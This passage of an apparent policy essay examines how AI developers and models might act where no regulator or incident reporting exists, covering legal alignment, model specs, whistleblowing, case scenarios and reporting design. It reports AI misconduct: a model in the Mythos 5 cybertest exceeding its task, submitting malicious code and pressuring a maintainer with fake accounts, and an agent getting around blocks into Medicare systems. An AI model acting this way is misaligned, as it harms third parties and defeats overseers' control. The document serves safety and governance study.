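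Local ethics committees can weigh these risks before anyone uses a tool, and their decisions differ. Kenya's health ministry, its digital health agency, the county and an ethics committee approved the Nairobi study, in which officers used the AI's advice to treat real patients. The ethics committee accepted Penda's general consent form as sufficient. In Kano, the state's research ethics committee approved a study in which the AI's advice never affected treatment. This design exposed patients to less risk, but it could not show whether the advice improved their health. Such committees usually review research, so a clinic that buys a chatbot may never have to consult one.

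A health ministry can compare a tool with other ways to spend the money. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large Nigerian trial in which adding one doctor to a public clinic significantly improved patients' outcomes. The comparison becomes urgent when outsiders pay for the tool, because free software may look like a bargain even if the ministry later has to pay to run and monitor it. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to primary care workers in 1,000 clinics.

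Calls for caution also come from within Africa. *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, a Devex opinion article that speaks of "our people" and "our clinicians", describes AI as a possible bridge for Africa's overburdened clinics but asks whether AI's supporters are honest about "the distance still to travel".

The developer knows most about how its model fails and should publish those error rates, but it should not decide alone how much risk patients accept. Its interests in making sales and avoiding scandals don't match the patients' interests. A working ministry or committee should make that decision or, if neither exists, the people closest to the patients. In testing, AI Consult raised so many red alerts about incomplete patient histories that Penda chose a more lenient threshold, a judgement that a developer in California would have had difficulty making.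 The alerts were medically reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the officers' work too much, and officers who see too many alerts start to ignore them.

### When withdrawal is right

A developer is right to withdraw a product when it does more harm than its absence would and nobody can fix it soon. Three of the four small models that Dahir tested in Somali gave almost no useful answers, even to harmless requests. A clinic in Mogadishu would lose little if the developer withdrew such a model, and the clinic's patients would stop receiving nonsensical answers.

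Mass surveillance is a different case. The clinic's benefits can be weighed against its harms because the same patients receive the good advice and the bad. If a government uses AI to track everyone who attends a protest, the government benefits and the protesters are harmed. The protesters can't opt out, and any added protection would depend on the government that is watching them. A local ministry's approval doesn't justify the sale when the ministry is the customer. The developer should refuse the sale, and the government would bear most of the loss.

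Withdrawing an AI system to prevent irreversible harm can also cause irreversible harm, which weakens the case for withdrawal. An undetected heart defect can kill a child, just as a wrong dose can. The case is strong when using the system would cause the permanent damage and waiting does little harm. For example, if an official asks a model to compile a list of a persecuted minority's home addresses, nobody can recall the list once it has circulated, and the developer's refusal wouldn't hurt anyone with a legitimate need.

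A developer can usually drop one customer or feature without leaving the country. If it withdrew entirely because the police misused its model, clinics and schools would lose the model too, while the police might be able to afford another supplier. Leaving makes sense if the state can force the developer to hand over users' conversations, because the developer can then no longer protect the people who confide in its chatbot.

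A company that does leave should give clinics time to prepare. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills. If it does, suddenly withdrawing a tool could leave patients worse off than if clinics had never used it. At Penda, however, the share of visits in which the tool's first alert was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among officers who used it, which suggests they had learned from it. That study lasted less than three months, so it can't show what happens to clinicians who have relied on a tool for years.

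## What should the model itself do?

A model should be just as honest and keep to the same limits in a country with no AI regulator as in one with a strict regulator. It should also take more care where a mistake would be serious and nobody is likely to correct it. It often doesn't know where the user is, so it can't rely on special rules for countries without oversight. Local law is an incomplete guide because several countries' laws may apply to one conversation, and sometimes none of them covers the question.

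### What a model knows about where it is

A model receives only what the product passes to it, usually the deployer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. The product may have estimated the user's country from their IP address without passing that on. The model then has to rely on clues in the instructions, what the user says and the language they write in, any of which can mislead.

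The deployer's instructions are usually the best clue to where the model is being used. But a clinic may not think to name its town, and a chain with branches in Nigeria and Ghana may use the same instructions in both. It may also be unclear whether a patient is there. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that in products other companies build, the model can't tell whether there is an end user separate from the deployer.

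Users' own words are more specific about where they are, but easy to misread. Someone who mentions a price in naira may be in Lagos, or in London asking on behalf of a parent. Language is the weakest clue, because a question in French could come from Paris, Dakar or Montreal, and many Nigerians write to chatbots in English.

A model that can identify the user's country may still have outdated information about its institutions. For example, a model trained before Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026 might tell a user in Hanoi that there is nowhere to report an AI incident.

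When the location matters, the model should ask for it. Cornelißen reports that under the version of the Model Spec OpenAI published in October 2026, a model should distinguish what a user has told it from what it has inferred. If the matter is unclear, sensitive or expensive, it should state its assumption or ask a question. Asking which town a patient is in takes a few seconds and can prevent a journey to the wrong hospital.

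### Why a language is not a sign of danger

A model should not be more suspicious of people because they seem to be in a country without oversight. Suppose, for illustration, that of every 10,000 people who ask about poisons, one means harm if they write in English and two if they write in Hausa. A model that refused all 10,000 Hausa questions would turn away 9,998 harmless people to stop two, and those two could ask again in English.

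Such a policy would also unfairly give people worse service because of what a few other speakers of their language do. The 2025 Model Spec has a rule, at its highest level of authority, that a model should apply the same reasoning to similar situations and should not discriminate by demographic details unless the law or the context requires it, as with an age limit. The same rule should apply to nationality.

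The language of a conversation gives a model some evidence of how reliable its answer is. Many models make more mistakes in Hausa than in English, so a model answering a parent's question about medicine in Hausa has reason to ask what strength is printed on the bottle and to write the dose in figures. The parent still gets help, and the model takes extra care because it might make a mistake, not because it suspects the parent's motives.

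### Which country's law applies

Suppose a Nigerian lender uses a Californian developer's model, which runs on servers in Ireland. While visiting Ghana, one of the lender's employees asks the model to assess a loan applicant who lives in Niger. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main options for deciding whose law such a model should follow. The table applies them to this case.

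| Deciding factor | Law that would apply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the system operates | Unclear, perhaps Nigeria's | An online system can operate in several countries at once |
| Where the servers are | Ireland's | A company can move servers to a country with weaker law |
| Where the developer is | California's | People in Niger have no say in it |
| Where the deployer is | Nigeria's | A lender can register where the law is weakest |
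| Where the user is | Ghana's | The employee is only visiting |
| Where the person affected lives | Niger's | The model may not know where that is |

The last option best protects the person who could be hurt, but it also means following bad laws, such as one that bars women from borrowing without a husband's consent. Kolt and colleagues don't choose among the options. They suggest starting from conflict of laws, the rules courts already use for cross-border disputes, and leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide. OpenAI's 2025 text mentions that the locations of the deployer and the user may matter, but it doesn't mention the location of other people affected, such as the loan applicant.

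A model can reduce the problem by following the rules that would bind a human in its position, whether or not they legally apply to software. For example, a model that handles loan applications should not lie to applicants, because a human loan officer may not. This helps in countries without an AI law, because nearly all of them have laws against fraud and theft. It works less well for offences that depend on intent, since it is unclear what would count as intent in a model.

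Kolt and colleagues also suggest that models use lawyers' methods for cases that no rule covers. For example, if a country requires banks to tell loan applicants why they were rejected but has no rule about AI lenders, a model could reason by analogy that AI lenders should give reasons too.

They describe obedience to law as a "lower bound", a minimum to which other standards add. The main defect of the local-law standard is that this minimum is very low in some countries. Their argument for obeying the law rests mostly on its legitimacy, since democratic societies make laws in public and can change them. A military government's decree has much less of that legitimacy, although a model may still have good reasons to obey that government's traffic rules.

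### Agents that obey the law

The question of whose law to follow is more urgent when a model can act, because an AI agent that can send emails, move money or change records can break laws that a chatbot could only discuss. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse to break the law, even when the people they work for order them to. Under this proposal, the law would place duties directly on agents without giving them rights. Anyone who wanted to use an agent in a sensitive setting, such as government, would first have to show that it obeys the law.

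They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their employer and obey the law only when that serves the employer. A drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit behaves the same way. A henchman breaks the law when:

gain > chance of getting caught × penalty

Suppose a lender would gain $20,000 by breaking a law that carries a $1 million fine, and its AI agent obeys the law only when the expected fine exceeds the gain. If the chance of getting caught is 5 percent, the expected fine is $50,000 and the agent obeys. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected fine is $10,000 and it doesn't. Such an agent may therefore behave well in Germany but break similar laws in a country with few inspectors. An agent that obeys the law for its own sake would behave the same in both countries, so building agents this way is most valuable where a country has decent laws but enforces them badly.

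O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge limits to the proposal that AI agents should follow the law. They are unsure which laws agents should follow, but think central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law (the law on compensation for injuries) matter much more than niche rules. They would let agents take some actions that might turn out to be illegal, as people do. They think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest when agents exercise government power, and they are unsure when such requirements are justified elsewhere.

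The proposal can't guide an agent where there is no law to follow. If a country has never regulated face recognition, an agent that only obeys the law has no reason to refuse to track everyone at a protest. If the country then passes a law requiring the tracking, obeying it makes the agent behave worse. Something besides local law has to limit what the agent does, and for now that is mostly the developer's document describing how its models should behave.

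### OpenAI's rules for its models

The 2025 Model Spec told models to work within applicable law, "including applicable local law for local deployments", but only in ways consistent with OpenAI's red lines. These prohibit using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, even where local law permits mass surveillance and despite the legal exception in OpenAI's localisation rule. OpenAI's rules also don't excuse a deployer from its own duties. Its *Usage policies* (2026) describe the rules as "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations".

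Under the 2025 text, a model was to act on its own initiative when harm was imminent, within limits. If a video shows someone working under scaffolding that is about to fall, the model should warn them. If a user reports a gas leak, it should suggest leaving and contacting the emergency services or the gas provider. It should not contact the police for a frightened user, because OpenAI classed that as overstepping.

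A side effect is anything an action changes beyond the task, such as a deleted file or an email to a stranger. OpenAI wants models to keep side effects few and, where possible, reversible. In October 2026 it moved this rule from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override, a change Mowshowitz regretted. The change may matter little in practice, because users could already authorise most side effects. But when the user is a lender's employee, they can waive the protection, and the loan applicants who bear the consequences have no say.

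Under another rule that stayed at the highest level, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. Mowshowitz thinks the rule should cover all effects, since treating only the side effects as real makes little sense.

The new version also has a section on human oversight, under which models should make their actions easy to follow, accept correction and shutdown, and flag signs that oversight has failed. They may not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step to another system. The overseers are mainly OpenAI, the deployer and the user. This oversight helps a clinic that wants its chatbot to be safe and needs to correct it, but it doesn't protect a patient from a clinic that doesn't care about safety.

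### Anthropic's approach and its legal critics

Anthropic relies less on rules than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 treats conscience and professional culture as a backstop in case the letter of the law permits something terrible. OpenAI has moved a little in this direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

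A model with good judgement can deal with a police request that neither a legislature nor a developer foresaw, but fixed rules make a model more predictable and make it easier for outsiders to show that it has broken one. The second advantage matters a lot where no regulator exists, because a journalist or a local charity may be the only one checking.

Legal scholars Kolt and colleagues argue that companies often choose the principles in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec opaquely and with too little public input. This criticism is compatible with Shany's preference for building limits into the model rather than relying on contract terms, since a limit can work well even if the wrong people chose it. Kolt and colleagues also argue that lawyers' methods of interpretation could help models apply vague principles more consistently.

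Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note that companies have little independent guidance on writing model specs, and try to supply some in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. People in Nigeria or Peru have had even less influence on these specs than Americans have, though the specs affect them more when no local rule covers the same issues.

### The same honesty and more care

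Two principles that may seem to conflict could guide a model in a country without oversight. It should be just as honest and keep the same limits whether or not anyone is watching. It should also take more care when more is at stake, when an action can't be undone, or when no one could correct an error in time.

The reason for a model to behave the same whether or not it is being tested is partly practical. Developers and governments learn about a model mainly by testing it, and a test is useless if the model behaves well only during tests. OpenAI gives this reason for telling models to treat side effects as real. In a country with no incident reporting, tests before release may be nearly all the evidence anyone has.

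The case for the second is that the same mistake does more damage where nobody catches it:

lasting harm = number of errors × share that nobody corrects in time × harm per error

Suppose a chatbot gives parents 100,000 answers about children's medicine doses in Berlin and 100,000 in a provincial town, and 100 answers in each place contain a dangerous error. Pharmacists and nurses catch 90 of the errors in Berlin and 10 in the town, so the errors reach 10 children in Berlin and 90 in the town. If the chatbot asked every parent to read out the label, and this halved its errors, it would protect five more children in Berlin and 45 more in the town, while taking each parent the same time in both places.

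The principles are compatible because honesty and limits determine what the model may do to people at all, while care determines how much it checks before acting. A good doctor tells the truth in a city hospital and in a village, but checks the dose twice in the village because there is no antidote nearby. Both ideas appear in OpenAI's current Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes respecting firm limits and accounting for foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

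The principles could still conflict if a model believed someone was monitoring it, because it might expect the monitor to catch its errors and so take less care. The model should decide how careful to be based on facts about the task, not guesses about whether anyone is watching. A user can tell it whether the hospital stocks an antidote or whether a borrower can appeal, but it can usually only guess whether a researcher is reading the conversation, and a wrong guess could hurt someone.

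A model should also take more care without refusing more often, since refusing is itself dangerous where people have no alternative. It can ask one more question, say that it is unsure, or list the signs that mean a patient must go to hospital at once.

### Whether a model should report harm to outsiders

A model may be the only witness to serious harm. Suppose a clinic uses an agent to manage its records and orders it to delete all mention of an overdose. No inspector will find out, and the staff may be afraid to speak. Many people would expect an honest bookkeeper in that position to tell someone outside the clinic. The argument for letting a model do the same is strongest where no law requires the clinic to report the overdose.

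OpenAI's 2025 rules list whistleblowing among the goals that a model must not pursue on its own. The company itself monitors for violations of its usage policies, and after human review it may refer cases to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if models decided which instructions to obey by OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company "would be in the position of adjudicating morality". In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could be grave, and society has made no arrangements for reports from AI.

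False alarms are the most serious difficulty. Suppose ten in ten million conversations involve a serious crime. A model that recognises all ten, and wrongly suspects only one in 1,000 of the others, would send about 10,010 reports, and about 10,000 of them would accuse innocent people. A developer could require stronger evidence before each report, but the model would then miss some of the real crimes. A model also can't interview witnesses, and someone could plant false documents to get a rival arrested.

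A lack of institutions makes a report from the model more valuable but also more dangerous. Where there is no AI regulator, the obvious recipient is the police, and in some countries a report to the police about a patient's abortion or sexuality could ruin or end a life. People who know that a chatbot may report them will stop telling it things it needs to know to help them. There may also be no official to dismiss a false report, and the accused may have no way to answer it.

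A model should therefore first report a problem to the people it works with. If the user is in danger, it should tell the user first, because only the user can immediately stop taking the wrong dose. The deployer can correct its own instructions, call back other patients and explain circumstances the model doesn't know about. The developer can fix the model for everyone or cut off a deployer that is doing harm. If the model is wrong, a message to any of them is easier to correct than an accusation sent to the police.

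This order fails when the deployer is responsible for the harm and the model has no way to reach the developer. Most chatbots can only write to the user. A developer that forbids outside reporting therefore has a duty to build an internal channel for the model's reports and have someone read them.

Without reporting anyone, a model can still refuse to delete the record of the overdose and say why. It can answer truthfully when a user asks what happened. If the mother wants to complain, it can help her write down the dose, the time and what the chatbot said, and suggest that she contact the medical council, a consumer agency or a lawyer. She then decides whether to report, and she can judge the risks better than the model can.

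### A patient with no ambulance service

A farmer writes to a clinic's chatbot that a snake has bitten his daughter on the foot. The chatbot tells him to call an ambulance, and he replies that there isn't one. It would be useless for the chatbot to repeat this or say that it can't give medical advice.

The chatbot should give more specific help here because the child could die, no doctor is there to correct it, and lost time can't be recovered. It should tell him to leave now in any vehicle, to keep the girl and especially her leg as still as possible, and not to cut the wound or tie the leg tightly. Someone else should phone hospitals on the way to find one with antivenom. The chatbot should not name a hospital unless it has reliable information about that hospital's stock, because driving to an invented address could kill her.

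OpenAI's 2025 rules only partly fit this case. Under them, a model was supposed to prevent imminent harm, but with a disclaimer and generic advice. It was also supposed to leave definitive medical advice to licensed professionals, though deployers could change that default. A clinic whose patients often can't reach a professional should consider changing it after its own staff have checked the emergency advice.

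### A lender with no appeals

A lender asks a model to assess 10,000 loan applications and write the rejection letters. The lender doesn't give reasons or hear appeals, and the law doesn't require it to. Lending is useful and legal, so the model should do the work, but it should assume that any errors will probably go uncorrected.

The model should judge similar applicants by the same standard and give no weight to their ethnic group or mother tongue. It should record the real reason for each rejection and tell the lender that a wrongly rejected applicant has no way to correct the mistake. It could also refer borderline cases to a person. For example, if 150 of the 200 applicants it would wrongly reject are among the 1,000 closest cases, a clerk who reviewed those 1,000 could prevent up to 150 wrongful rejections.

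If the lender refuses to pay for the clerk, the model should accept that decision, because running an unreviewed process is the lender's choice and no applicant is in immediate danger. But the model should not deceive the applicants. If the lender wants the letters to say that the law makes its decisions final, the model should decline to write that, because it is false, and offer a letter that gives the true reason.

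### A police request that no law forbids

A police force gives a model photographs of a peaceful protest and asks for the names and addresses of everyone in them. The country has no law on face recognition or data protection, so the model could comply under the local-law standard.

A model asked for a list of protesters should refuse, because the list is no less dangerous to the people on it when no law prohibits it. OpenAI's red line on mass surveillance also covers the request. The model should refuse openly. If it pretended to comply and returned a list with deliberate mistakes, it would be lying, and innocent people could go to prison.

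A request to find one robbery suspect in footage from a shop is different. Police everywhere do this work, and the shopkeeper is entitled to protection too. If the developer's rules allow it, a model could help compare images while stressing that a resemblance is not proof and that an officer must look for other evidence. The limits of the search matter, as the face recognition case in Buenos Aires showed.

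The police could also split up the forbidden task by submitting one face at a time, each with a story about a robbery. Every request would look ordinary to the model, so its own judgement can't solve this problem. The developer has to decide which police forces to serve and watch for such patterns across conversations.

As in the dispute over Anthropic's military contract, the objection that a company is overruling a government is much weaker if no parliament has considered the question. In either case, the police can still investigate crimes in other ways if the model refuses.

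### An agent that finds leaked records

A clinic sends an agent to compare the prices of medical suppliers. During the search, the agent opens a public web folder and finds a hospital's records on thousands of patients. No authority in the country accepts reports of leaked data.

The agent should stop opening files once it knows what they are, copy none of them, and note the address and time. It should then tell the clinic what it found and offer to draft a message to the hospital. The clinic should approve the message before the agent sends it, because nobody asked the agent to email a stranger, and a hospital employee might mistake an unapproved message for blackmail.

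Deleting the folder could destroy the hospital's only copy of the records. Changing the folder's settings would mean entering another organisation's system without permission, and a public warning would lead thieves to the records before the hospital could close the folder. OpenAI's 2025 text told agents never to go beyond the task's agreed scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

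Because of this restraint, the records stay exposed until morning if the clinic's manager is asleep, and a manager who doesn't care may never pass on the warning. The clinic can reduce the delay by giving the agent permission in advance to notify the owners of leaked records, using fixed wording and copying in the manager. If the manager ignores the message, the agent can use the developer's internal channel, where one exists. If the folder belonged to the clinic, the agent could suggest switching off public access, which the clinic could easily reverse.

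### What models say and what they do

All of this advice assumes that a model will refrain from actions it recognises as harmful, but recent evidence shows that it may not. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general products were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

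AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attack caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The problem was especially marked in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

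The experiment used hacking tasks with some safeguards off, so it can't show how often a clinic's chatbot would ignore its own judgement. Newer Claude models attacked less often but wrote more often that they were in a test, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thought the situation was simulated.

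A lender can't rely on asking a model whether it would treat applicants fairly. The lender would learn more by submitting 200 pairs of applications that are identical except for names from different ethnic groups, and comparing the decisions. A clinic should likewise watch what an agent does with invented records before giving it access to patients' records, and should let it delete or send only what its work requires.

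## What can stand in for a regulator and an incident reporting system?

A developer and its deployers can build much of an incident reporting system themselves, and they can pay outsiders to inspect products and settle complaints. They can't replace a regulator's power to demand documents or fine a company that stays silent. Even rich countries lack parts of such a system. For example, in June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website. The government was notified by email 83 days later, and nobody read the email until the following afternoon.

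### The Medicare breach

OpenAI asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the model got around repeated blocks and into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics and no patient's records were involved.

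The case is useful mainly because the government later released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. The table is based on the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Stage | Australian dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
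| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

The longest delay, 54 days, came before OpenAI noticed the breach. Its security team documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. A reporting deadline would not have shortened this delay, because such deadlines normally run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. To shorten it, OpenAI would have had to check its agents' activity sooner.

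OpenAI reported a break-in by its own agent to an email address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Outside researchers who had found a flaw would normally write to that address. Staff found OpenAI's message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox.

OpenAI probably had no general duty to report. Australia requires operators of critical infrastructure to report significant cyber incidents within 12 hours, but that rule applies to the organisation under attack, not to a company whose software attacks it. Services Australia already knew of a similar gap. In its plans for breaches at other companies, the agency acknowledged that it had no legal authority to make them share information, even when Medicare numbers were affected, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

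So far the breach has led to more promises than rules. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. As EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, the review created no duty to report and set no start date, although some headlines announced that Australia would make reporting mandatory. The government plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)), and legislation is due in 2027. OpenAI apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and promised to report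 incidents immediately, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*.

Australia also had advantages that many countries lack. Its cyber security agency could investigate the server, and its prime minister could complain to OpenAI's chief executive in person. A developer that finds a similar breach in a smaller country may not know whom to call. It could prepare by agreeing on a named contact in each country where people use its models, such as the health ministry or the national computer emergency team, and by testing the contact's phone number twice a year.

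### Who can report a problem

People affected by a product often know about failures that its developer can't see. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, medicines and pesticides, and recommend several channels for different groups. Their best figures come from aviation, where one study estimated that 91 percent of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife reached the regulator's systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent.

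For the provincial clinic's medicine chatbot, the equivalent would be a free telephone line for parents, a short form for nurses and pharmacists, and a report button beside each answer. The mother in the overdose case would not have pressed the button, because she had no reason to doubt the answer when she read it. A hospital doctor is more likely to discover the mistake, so the clinic should give local hospitals the telephone number and ask them to find out where parents got their dosing advice. Women's groups and patients' associations could pass on complaints from people who don't trust the clinic.

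A developer should accept complaints in every language it advertises for its product. If it says its chatbot answers in Hausa, people should be able to complain in Hausa, by voice as well as in writing. A developer that can't afford this loses its main way of learning whether the Hausa answers are safe.

Staff who report problems also need some protection. A nurse who reports the clinic's chatbot may lose her job, so the person who takes her call should be able to keep her name from both the clinic and the developer. A fully anonymous report protects her better, but nobody can call her back for missing details, such as which syrup the child took.

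### What to report and by when

A company could adopt the reporting schedule in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act in every country. The deadlines of two, ten and 15 days are outer limits, and the company must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the harm. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause.

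The Medicare breach shows why a company that copies Article 73's deadlines should not also copy its triggers. The breach would probably not have counted as a serious incident, because it injured nobody and disrupted no essential service. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader set of triggers on ten incidents. Some events, such as a developer losing control of a model, called for immediate action whether or not anyone had been hurt. This was modelled on the World Health Organization's (WHO) rule that a single case of smallpox must always be reported. Incidents with the same cause also counted together, as they do under EU rules for banks. Even so, the triggers screened out three of the ten incidents, including one in which someone had failed to pass on a credible warning.

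A company could combine both approaches. The last three rows of this table are suggestions that go beyond Article 73.

| Event | Example | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | An agent disables a hospital's power supply | 2 days |
| Death | The child dies of the overdose | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | The child survives with liver damage | 15 days |
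| Unauthorised entry into someone else's system | The Medicare breach | 2 days |
| Dangerous error caught in time | A pharmacist stops the overdose | 15 days |
| The same error at two clinics | Both chatbots misjudge the same syrup | 15 days |

Under the two-day rule, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by 14 August, almost four weeks before it did.

These deadlines are too long for warning other users. If a fault injures two patients a day, waiting 15 days means 30 more injuries. The developer should warn clinics within hours and send the full report later, even though some early warnings will be wrong.

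Some harms build up without any single incident that would trigger a report. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in how often these harms occur, as banks do with fraud losses. If pharmacists normally correct three of the chatbot's doses per 10,000 answers but correct nine after an update, the developer should investigate even though no child has been hurt.

A company could structure its incident reports using the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. Governments can adapt the framework to their own laws. If clinics in four countries describe their incidents in the same terms, someone can see that all four involve the same syrup.

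Callers are unlikely to answer 29 questions over the telephone while a child is in intensive care, so they should have to give only what the chatbot advised, what happened, when, and how to reach the family. The developer can add the model version and the clinic's instructions, and a pharmacist can judge the severity.

### Who outside the company sees the reports

In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with reports going to an independent body. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. A company in a country without a regulator has only voluntary reporting, so it should expect both problems.

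The outside body could be a poison centre, a university hospital or a medical association. A poison centre would suit the medicine chatbot because the centre's staff already answer calls about overdoses and could help the child at once. The centre should receive reports at the same time as the developer, because if the developer forwards only the reports it considers genuine, the centre can't tell what is missing.

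A single reporting channel may not be able to serve every purpose. Wei and Heim explain that people report mistakes more freely when they don't fear punishment, but holding a company to account requires evidence that may lead to punishment. Few systems try to do both. The clinic could let nurses report near misses to the poison centre in confidence and handle families' complaints separately. But confidentiality promised to a nurse should not keep a family from learning why their child was injured, so the family needs its own right to see the chatbot conversation.

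### Outside inspection and its cost

Incident reports reveal faults only after a product is in use. Outside inspectors can find some faults earlier, but inspection is expensive and few people in poorer countries can do it. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 people who do this work in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Access to a closed model can cost thousands of dollars, and large tests also need computing power, which many of these inspectors lack. About 75 percent of the world's clusters of AI chips are in the United States.

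Adapting a foreign test also takes time. Dias describes how researchers in India reworked an American bias test that didn't cover caste. They checked the questions by hand, removed some and added others, and hired people to judge whether the new ones made sense in India. They then had to translate everything into seven languages, check the translations, and devise new ways of scoring the answers before they could test a model.

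A developer could remove some of these costs by giving local inspectors free access and computing credits, but it should not choose which results they publish. Checking a narrow product can also take fairly little time. Two pharmacists who each grade 40 answers an hour can both check the same 1,000 answers about children's medicines in 25 hours each.

Passing such a test proves less than it may seem to. When inspectors find no dangerous errors in a random sample, a common rule of thumb gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

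highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of answers checked

If an inspection of 1,000 answers finds no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be about three in 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot that gives 100,000 such answers a year would make about 300 dangerous errors. Inspection can keep a very bad product away from patients, but the clinic still needs the telephone line to find rarer faults.

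### Relying on another country's review

Small countries can draw on WHO's assessments of medicines instead of testing every medicine from the beginning. Through its prequalification programme, WHO reviews manufacturers' data, inspects their factories and lists the products that meet its standards. United Nations agencies use the list when they buy medicines. If the manufacturer agrees, WHO also shares its detailed assessments with national regulators, which then aim to decide whether to approve the medicine within 90 days.

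The European Medicines Agency has a procedure, now called EU-M4all, for medicines intended for use outside the EU. The agency applies its usual scientific standards but weighs the benefits and risks for the patients who will take the medicine. Experts from those patients' countries can take part, and each country still makes its own decision. In 2015 the agency gave a favourable opinion on Mosquirix, a malaria vaccine for African children. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi then introduced it in a pilot programme in 2019, and WHO recommended wider use in 2021.

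A similar division of work could suit AI. A government institute in a rich country could test whether a model refuses requests for poisons and how often it invents facts. Pharmacists in Lagos would then only need to check for local faults that a foreign test would miss.

Borrowed reviews are less reliable for AI products than for medicines. A tablet made this year should be the same as the one the agency reviewed, but a developer or a clinic can alter a chatbot at any time. Reviewers should therefore state which version they tested, and local staff should ask the chatbot the same short set of questions after every update. A foreign institute may also have tested only for hacking and weapons risks, in which case its approval would be almost no evidence that the chatbot gives correct doses for children.

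### Complaints and compensation

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should provide or join a complaints procedure for people they may have harmed. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for an effective procedure, which the table applies to the clinic.

| Criterion | What the clinic and the developer could do |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | Let an outside panel overturn their decisions |
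| Accessible | Take complaints free of charge in every language the chatbot uses |
| Predictable | Publish the steps and a date for each reply |
| Equitable | Give the family the conversation record and access to an independent adviser |
| Transparent | Keep the family informed and publish the number of complaints and their outcomes |
| Compatible with rights | Never make a payment conditional on silence |
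| A source of learning | Use complaints to correct the chatbot |
| Based on dialogue | Ask nurses and patients how the procedure should work |

According to the official commentary, companies should not use such a procedure to keep people out of court. This matters even where courts are slow, because a company has less reason to make a fair offer to a family that can't go anywhere else.

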